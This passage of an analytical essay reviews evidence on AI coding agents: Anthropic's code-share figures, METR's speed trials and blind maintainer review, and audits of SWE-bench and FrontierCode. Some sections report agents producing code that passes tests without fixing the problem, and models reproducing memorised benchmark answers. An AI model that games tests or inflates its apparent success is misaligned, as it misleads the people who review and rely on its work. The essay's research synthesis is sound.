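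They have counted different things, though. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was true only of some teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to The Decoder, the company's leadership put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included.

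A share this high rules out the strongest skeptical claim, that agents are useless for serious software, because Anthropic's business depends on its code and it accepts what Claude writes. But the share doesn't include the attempts that engineers threw away, the corrections they asked for, or the bugs they found later. If an agent succeeded in half of its attempts and engineers reran it until they got something acceptable, it would write 100% of the merged code despite failing half the time.

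Claude also has a lot of human help. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude did large parts of a job under close human direction. The quality of the code therefore depends on the engineers as well as Claude.

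If a colleague needed 20 minutes to review an engineer's daily output in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much code with the same care would take 15 hours. Unless most of the new code needs little checking, Anthropic's engineers must be reviewing it less carefully or leaving much of the review to AI.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful work, either. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code earlier in 2026, it called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold increase would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, line for line, and no more verbose, which the skeptics dispute.

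Outsiders can't easily check how well the code works. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even METR, which had seen the redacted material, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

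Staff estimates of their own productivity don't fill the gap. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was lower. METR (2026) had reviewed the use of an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of estimating such effects. Anthropic's engineers are also an unusual group, because they get early access to new models and work with the people who built them.

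### Motives on both sides

Ptacek's accusation of spite concerns the skeptics' motives. Programmers earn their living from a skill that agents make less scarce, so they have reason to hope agents fail. Ptacek found this ironic in a profession "premised on automating other people's jobs away". Even Karpathy, an enthusiast by then, said telling a model in words what code to write "hurts the ego a bit".

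Some objections come from what programmers value about their work. Glyph argues that programmers are artists and should reject AI as other artists have. McQuaid (2026), who leads the software project Homebrew, wrote in January that people who call the tools useless, or refuse to use them because they are unethical, haven't understood how much has changed. A better model can prove that the tools are useful, but it has little bearing on whether using them is ethical.

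Enthusiasts have financial interests too. Anthropic published its 90% figure while preparing to sell shares, and Ptacek's employer promotes its servers as a place to run agents. In October 2025 Karpathy wondered whether the industry was exaggerating what agents could do in order to raise money. The developer behind Ludicity, a skeptic who sells engineering services, claims that endorsing AI would have brought in millions within two years.

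A speaker's motives matter most when readers have to take their word for something, such as how much time an agent saved, and much less when there is a log or a bug that anyone can reproduce. A statement deserves extra weight when it goes against what the speaker would like to be true. Sanfilippo doesn't want AI to succeed economically and worries about programmers losing their jobs, yet he concluded that for most projects writing the code yourself "is no longer sensible". Anthropic's admission that its code volume overstates its productivity deserves extra weight for the same reason.

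### What better models fix

Karpathy's remarks before and after December 2025 show which complaints a better model can remove. By January 2026 he no longer saw simple syntax errors as the problem. But he said agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, failed to ask when they were confused, and rarely pushed back against a bad idea. They might also write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He had complained about bloated code in October, so this fault remained after what he called the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades.

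His list is almost a year old, and some of it probably no longer applies to later models, though Luu's experience with models from 2026 suggests that invented explanations remain a problem.

As models improve, developers may see far fewer failures but find the remaining ones harder to detect. A syntax error usually stops a program from running, so the developer notices it at once, but code based on a wrong assumption can run normally and pass its tests.

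Human attention also stays just as limited when models improve. Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, explains that reviewers miss bugs they aren't looking for, overlook ones that keep recurring, and tire from having to stay constantly alert. Better models can even make review worse by giving people a reason to relax. Willison once had a rule never to commit code he couldn't explain to someone else. In a passage quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, he has since admitted to reviewing less as agents become more reliable.

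Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks and its user misses a quarter of the failures, so 5% of tasks end with an unnoticed fault. A new model fails on only 5% of tasks, and the user stops checking. This saves the time spent on review, but the rate of unnoticed faults is still 5%. If the user now completes three times as many tasks, the number of unnoticed faults triples.

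## The view that developers misjudge their own speed, and the trials that test it

Skeptics and enthusiasts both argue mostly from their own experience with agents. People who hold the third view distrust that experience, good or bad. They think a developer can use an agent all day and still be wrong about whether it saved time, so someone has to measure the result.

Developers can easily misjudge how much time an agent saves. A developer who says that an agent saved an hour is comparing the time the task took with a guess at how long it would have taken by hand, because developers seldom do the same task twice. They may guess too high if the work felt easy or one task went very well, and too low after a frustrating afternoon. On this view, complaints about wasted time deserve no more trust than praise.

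Randomized trials record how long tasks take instead of relying on developers' estimates, but these times are only indirect evidence of reliability. A developer who checks and repairs everything an agent writes may lose time but deliver sound code, while one who checks nothing may finish very quickly but deliver the agent's faults. The times therefore fully reflect an agent's failures only if developers hold the finished work to the same standard with and without AI.

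### METR's trial of early 2025

The main support for this view is a trial that Becker and colleagues ran at METR between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour.

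Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool or none; otherwise, they had to avoid generative AI. Most used Cursor's chat window or agent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer later asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

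The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in average time was larger, at 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance, judging by the developers' own estimates from before the tasks were randomly assigned.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. On a task that takes an hour by hand, they thought AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, but on average it had raised the time to about 71. They were wrong by 39 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, at the bottom of the interval, they were wrong by 22 points. The outside experts who forecast the result were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% cut, and the 54 machine learning researchers predicted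 38%.

These developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, but they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of screen recordings labelled by activity. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that these findings are speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each.

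The developers' misjudgment is itself one of the five explanations for the slowdown, because they thought AI was helping and kept using it. Nobody had to use it, so if they had realised that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the slowdown should have been close to zero.

AI also slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer said that in a specialised part of the code that he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought that AI had saved three hours, though the trial gives reason to doubt such estimates. Developers also said that AI did worse in big, complex codebases and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

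The remaining explanation is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the results away and wrote the code by hand. More than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. In the labelled recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task, and another 4% waiting for it.

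The quality of the finished work stayed about the same, so these timings are more informative about reliability than most. The projects had strict standards, and pull requests written with AI didn't look worse than those written without it. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, but a difference that small could be due to chance. So the AI's faults mostly took up the developers' time and didn't end up in the projects. The trial can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from those faults and how much came from the developers already being quick by hand.

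The evidence weakens some common objections. The developers mostly used the best models available at the time, so outdated tools don't explain the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, which weakens the reasonable objection that inexperience was to blame. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Becker and colleagues still leave open whether people with far more practice would have done better.

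After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps partly because they thought it was faster. Some also said that work with AI took less effort, which can be a sensible reason to prefer a slower tool.

### One participant's nine tasks with AI

One of the 16 developers was the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends in the spring of 2025, the maintainer completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, and wrote a report on each.

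Several of the nine involved writing large numbers of similar tests. The agent kept adding needless comments and ignoring the project's conventions, even though the neighbouring folders were full of examples. After the maintainer had put a lot of work into the prompt, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some bizarre way, and the maintainer would restart it with the same prompt. One batch, estimated at one hour, took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

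The maintainer doesn't treat that overrun as proof. The tests might have taken even longer by hand, and some tasks without AI overran too, such as an infrastructure job that took 90 minutes instead of 60. But the reports do show how a slow method can feel fast. Getting the agent to do everything became a sort of game, more fun than writing the same code over and over. Reading the reports afterwards, the maintainer saw that the stumbles had added up to a lot of lost time. On the tasks without AI, the only thing to do was write code for a familiar project.

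The maintainer doubts that lack of practice with agents explains much of the slowdown, since the tools weren't hard to learn. But the maintainer now thinks that working with one agent at a time is the wrong way to use them, and that it would be better to write detailed instructions for all nine tasks, start nine agents, and review each one's work as it came in. METR's trial wasn't designed to measure that way of working.

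### The follow-up that METR called unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

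Task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The interval for the returning developers also overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

Some people online claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, points out that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable answer. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

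Recruitment was the first problem, because more developers now refused to do half of their tasks without AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but said, "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

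The tasks that 30% to 50% of participants told METR (2026) they had held back could hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes by hand. On six of them AI helps only a little and cuts the time to 57 minutes, but on the other four it cuts the time to 15. The true change across all ten is from 600 minutes to

(6 × 57) + (4 × 15) = 402 minutes,

or −33%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial sees only the other six and reports −5%. The coin flip was perfectly fair, but it never applied to the tasks that mattered most. One real participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A task like that would have a change of −90%.

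Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the measured times without AI would be too short, which would again make AI look less helpful.

When an agent runs for a long time, the time spent on a task can mean either the total time elapsed or the time the developer spends working on it. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, using the agent saves no elapsed time but cuts the developer's working time by 67%. Developers told METR that they found it hard to report times for this kind of work.

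METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true gain. This is plausible, but the size of the understatement depends on how well developers can pick out the tasks on which AI helps most, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about how much AI helped them.

The blogger TFD (2026) examined this using METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The change across the whole sample was −6%. It was −12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and −5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative, but TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those near the top of the observed range. The result was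 −20%, which TFD presents as a rough exercise, not a best guess. The true gain could be larger if many of the withheld tasks were like the one that would have taken 20 hours.

### Estimating gains without a control group

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session by hand. It then divided these estimates by the time staff had actively spent, and found time savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

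METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true gains are much lower. The model's estimates were usually higher than those of people who knew the work. Staff also used Claude Code for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have done. In one check of eight pull requests, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated working time, so doing them quickly didn't save that time. And people spend only part of the day coding. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings gets 20 hours' worth of work done in eight, or 2.5 times as much.

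The person with the largest saving kept an average of at least 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. This is a correlation among seven people, but it supports the complaint that trials in which developers work on one task at a time understate what agents can do.

### Earlier trials, with different answers

The slowdown METR measured surprised people partly because earlier trials had all found gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports one such trial, which recruited 95 programmers through a freelancing site. They wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested code as they typed.

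Google ran a similar trial on its own staff in the summer of 2024. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) wanted a task closer to real company work, so they had 96 engineers add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote short passages on request. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

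Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave some developers access to Copilot and observed their everyday work. The study was later published in a journal as *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

| Trial | AI tools | People and work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
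| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Copilot, suggesting code | 95 programmers, one small set task | Task time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's completion and editing features | 96 engineers, one set task in unfamiliar code | Task time | About 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, suggesting code | 4,867 company developers, everyday work | Completed pull requests | 26% more |
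| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, with chat and an agent | 16 experts, tasks in their own projects | Task time | 19% longer |
| METR's follow-up | Increasingly agents such as Claude Code | 57 experienced developers, tasks in their own projects | Task time | 18% shorter (returning), 4% shorter (new) |

None of the first three trials tested a coding agent, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also differ from METR's first trial in so many ways that nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the different results, though some of the reasons why the results differ are fairly clear.

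Writing the web server was close to an ideal task for AI. It was small and self-contained, the programmers could see the tests, and the model had probably been trained on many similar programs. A fix to a million-line project has none of these advantages, and a developer who has worked on the project for five years needs much less help.

The field experiments also found smaller gains among more experienced developers. According to MIT Sloan, recent hires and junior developers completed 27% to 39% more work with Copilot, compared with 8% to 13% for senior developers. But in a study at Google by Paradis and colleagues, engineers who spent more of the day coding seemed to gain more from AI, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All the engineers in that study were new to the code they worked on. This may be because familiarity with a codebase, rather than programming skill,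 reduces how much AI helps.

The field experiments counted completed pull requests instead of timing tasks. If developers complete 26% more pull requests in the same number of hours, each one takes about 21% less time, which happens to match Google's result. This conversion is valid only if the pull requests are the same size, and AI may lead people to split their work into smaller ones. METR avoided the problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomization. The 26% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 46%, and the results varied between companies.

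None of these trials counted the time of everyone involved. METR counted the developer's time, including changes made after review, but not the reviewer's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews then took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often, so the firms' software output didn't rise as much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study with a similar result, in which developers wrote far more code but the amount of software released rose less. Firms choose when to adopt AI, so comparing them gives weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial.

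### Trials from 2026

The newer trials mostly measure what developers give up for speed. In one by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. PPC Land reported that those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz on what they had just used, compared with 67% for those without it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe, within 50 minutes. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, and beginners did as well as students with stronger backgrounds.

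The researchers then asked the students about their own code and gave them 20 minutes to add features to it without the agent. Students who had used the agent understood their code much less well. Their extended programs scored slightly better overall, but only because they had started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Developers may lose some of the time an agent saves on the first version to extra work later.

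Balepur and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a model well behind the current ones, with students working on a small game rather than professionals on a large project. Their result still helps in judging self-reports, because the agent's users said they understood their code less, and their answers to the questions confirmed it. They preferred the agent anyway because it was quick and easy to use. Developers can evidently notice some drawbacks of AI, even though METR's participants didn't notice that it slowed them down.

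Researchers can avoid METR's recruitment problem by giving AI to people who don't have it yet, so that nobody has to give it up. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Social scientists who had already adopted agents by choice produced more research than those who hadn't, so simply comparing users with non-users would have made agents look better than the randomized comparison did.

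Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and people given access to an agent don't always use it. Among those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. This kind of trial would be hard to repeat with software developers because so few still work without AI.

The blogger who corrected the misreading of METR's follow-up doubts that anyone can now run an effective controlled trial on developers. A large employer can at least make some of its staff work without AI for a day. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), the registration of a trial by Stanford researchers, describes a plan to do this at an IT services firm in India. The firm took away participants' usual AI tools without warning. The researchers then randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker Claude model, or a choice of weaker and stronger ones.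 Everyone would work on 14 programming tasks over two sessions of three and a half hours, and hidden tests would score the code.

The registration contains no results. The trial will measure how much code passes hidden tests in a fixed time, which is different from what METR measured. The researchers also dropped every task that the best model could solve on its first attempt using only the written instructions. This leaves more for people to contribute, but, like the withholding of tasks in METR's follow-up, it removes work on which AI would have saved the most time.

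### What errors about speed imply about complaints

The best-known error in developers' self-reports is the 39-point gap between believed and measured changes in task time in METR's first trial, which studied 16 people using early-2025 tools on code they knew unusually well. It is unknown whether today's developers make errors that large, and for some of them such an error wouldn't change the conclusion that the tools save time. An error of 39 points turns a believed 20% reduction in task time into a 19% increase, but it turns a believed 90% reduction into a 51% reduction, which still more than halves the time.

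The slowdown in the trial doesn't prove that agents are unreliable, though skeptics often cite it that way. AI could slow an expert down by writing correct code that takes a while to ask for and read. The acceptance rate and the hour that one developer wasted are better evidence of unreliability, but both come from tools that have since improved a great deal.

The trial doesn't discredit all complaints either, because many of them don't depend on a guess about time. If an agent called a function that doesn't exist, for example, a developer can prove it by running the code. But developers who say that checking an agent's work took longer than writing the code themselves would have are making the same kind of estimate that METR's participants got wrong. Survey answers about how many hours AI saves are also estimates of this kind. METR (2026) has since asked 349 technical workers how much more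 value AI lets them create, rather than how much faster they are, but those answers are estimates too.

METR's participants also overestimated how much AI helped them. The third view holds that developers can underestimate AI's help too, but these trials offer little support for that. In METR's analysis of its own sessions, several staff members guessed smaller time savings than the language model had calculated, but METR thinks the model's figures were too high. None of these trials asked developers how often an agent's work had been faulty and then counted the faults, which would be a fair test of whether developers exaggerate in their complaints.

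## Whether code that passes the tests survives review and maintenance

Skeptics claim that code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unfit to use. Researchers can check this fairly directly by asking maintainers whether they would merge code that has passed the tests, or by following agents' code in live projects to see how much of it needs fixing later. Timing developers is a poor check, because they usually repair an agent's code before they count the task as finished.

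### METR's blind review

In March 2026, METR published the best test of this kind so far, a blind review of 296 pull requests from agents and 47 from people. The four reviewers were maintainers, two of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. Their reviews covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents' code came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

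The maintainers accepted each pull request or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close the pull request was to being ready. In the main analysis they saw only code that had passed the tests, and METR counted everything else as rejected. This would understate the agents' performance if the tests often failed good code, so METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues. They found a valid fix for only one issue. METR also made review easier to pass by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests and by deleting leftover debugging files.

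METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of human changes that the maintainers accepted. The test scores don't change, because all of the human fixes pass the tests. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the passing changes were unfit to merge, although these averages imply closer to four in ten.

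The adjustment is based on only 47 changes, so the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true human rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted as little as 40% of human work. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and accepted them too readily. If so, the fair baseline is lower than 68%, and the agents did somewhat better than METR's figures suggest.

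Reviewers might also have been rejecting agents' work over minor problems. METR checked this by accepting any change that the maintainer rated at least 80% ready. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The gap looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. The exact numbers are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks.

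### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests for three main reasons. The least serious was poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. More seriously, some changes broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Developers who complain about these faults are describing problems that maintainers also find when they don't know who wrote the code.

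The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing code that didn't do what it was supposed to. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more work accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to poor quality and fewer to failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, a difference that mattered to maintainers but that a buyer comparing only test scores would have missed.

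It is much less clear whether the gap is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the result depends on which models and projects METR includes. For models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed on scikit-learn. These results are not enough to predict the gap for a model released in late 2026.

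METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt, with no feedback, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, before the improvement that Karpathy and Sanfilippo describe. The study therefore supports skepticism about the agents of 2024 and 2025, but it provides little evidence about how often today's agents write code that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject.

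### Harder tasks and the cost of repair

In August 2025 METR had published a smaller study with worse results. It used 18 tasks from two projects in METR's first speed trial, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

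All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the main function wrong despite passing. Apart from errors in the main function, these faults were about as common in passing changes as in failing ones. Test results were therefore a poor guide to the rest of an agent's work, although four changes are too few to show much.

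The two studies differ too much for the change from "none" to "about half" to show progress. The human fixes in the March 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 one. METR's own staff did the earlier reviews, knew they were reading an agent's code, and counted missing tests as a fault, whereas the later maintainers ignored them. Both projects have unusually high standards. David Rein, who posted the results online for METR, cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

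The 2025 study, unlike the later one, estimated how long repairs would take. The reviewers thought a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the agent's changes ready to merge, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The whole task had taken a maintainer about 78 minutes. A rejection rate therefore can't be converted directly into wasted effort. If those rough guesses are right, code that passed the tests but that no maintainer would merge could still save time, provided that writing the instructions and reading the result took less than about 50 minutes.

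### When the tests themselves are wrong

Benchmark scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

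The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions. In one task, the agent must change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author chose and that doesn't appear in the task description. An agent that solves the problem without using that name fails.

Another 18.8% had tests for work that the description left out. One human pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Agents often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

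About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others would score about 84%, or higher if it guessed the missing details or had seen them before. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were bad. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve and judged 14 to be invalid. The two audits used different samples and reviewers, so some disagreement is unsurprising.

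Both audits concentrated on tasks that agents had failed. This helps find tests that are too strict but is likely to miss tests that let bad code through, because agents usually pass those tasks. METR's maintainers instead examined code that had passed, and they found that tests had let bad code through.

A model may also have seen the answers in training, because the benchmark's projects are public and AI companies train models on public code. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying to get them to reproduce details they hadn't been given. GPT-5.2 produced the exact human fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Gemini 3 Flash did the same for another task from little more than its ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a third fix word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost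 impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the description didn't specify but that was introduced in a later version of the software.

This kind of memorization raises test scores, but it probably doesn't explain why METR's maintainers rejected so much of the agents' code, because an agent that had reproduced the original fix would have submitted code very similar to what the project had merged.

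Even where the benchmark is sound, it covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain report that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes and that engineers rated 91% as taking less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. The score also depends on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup in February 2026, models did significantly better. METR's maintainers had reviewed code from the older setup.

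### Benchmarks that replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

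If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, models that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Loose tests could be one reason. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share that the automated review found. Descriptions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour were also common.

Current alternatives include DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the one closest to the skeptics' concern is FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also decided what a change must do before they would merge it. An agent that fails any of these requirements gets zero for the task. Otherwise,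 its score depends on how many of the less important criteria it meets.

Some of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. The agent must write its own tests, which have to fail on the original, broken code to show that they detect the bug. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may add. A language model judges readability and style. Another model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that good solutions aren't rejected over a function's name.

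One of the published tasks is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program behaved correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where warnings go, the first line would end up in one place and the rest in another. Zechner expects small faults like this to accumulate.

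According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the October 2026 version, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. The new scores are lower because the tasks are harder, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 43% more essential rules to meet.

Maintainers might accept more of the work than a score of 45.5% suggests. A passing solution can still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that pass is at least as high as the score. The standard may also be stricter than real review. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, partly because Cognition found flaws in the merged code. METR's maintainers accepted only two-thirds of human changes, so a benchmark of this kind needs a human score to show how far behind the agents are.

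Cognition also has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still need the kind of product it builds. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but that is the company's own analysis, and the tasks are private to keep models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Still, FrontierCode offers some evidence on current models, which METR's review can't. The best agents of October 2026 often left out something a maintainer had considered essential, at least on their first attempt at difficult tasks.

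### Acceptance on GitHub

Studying live projects avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because the tasks are real and the maintainer's decision has consequences. Much of the research uses a collection, described in *AIDev* (2026), of 932,791 pull requests from agents in 116,211 projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares the collection's pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) with human ones from some of the same projects. All the pull requests it compares date from December 2024 to July 2025. The merge rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

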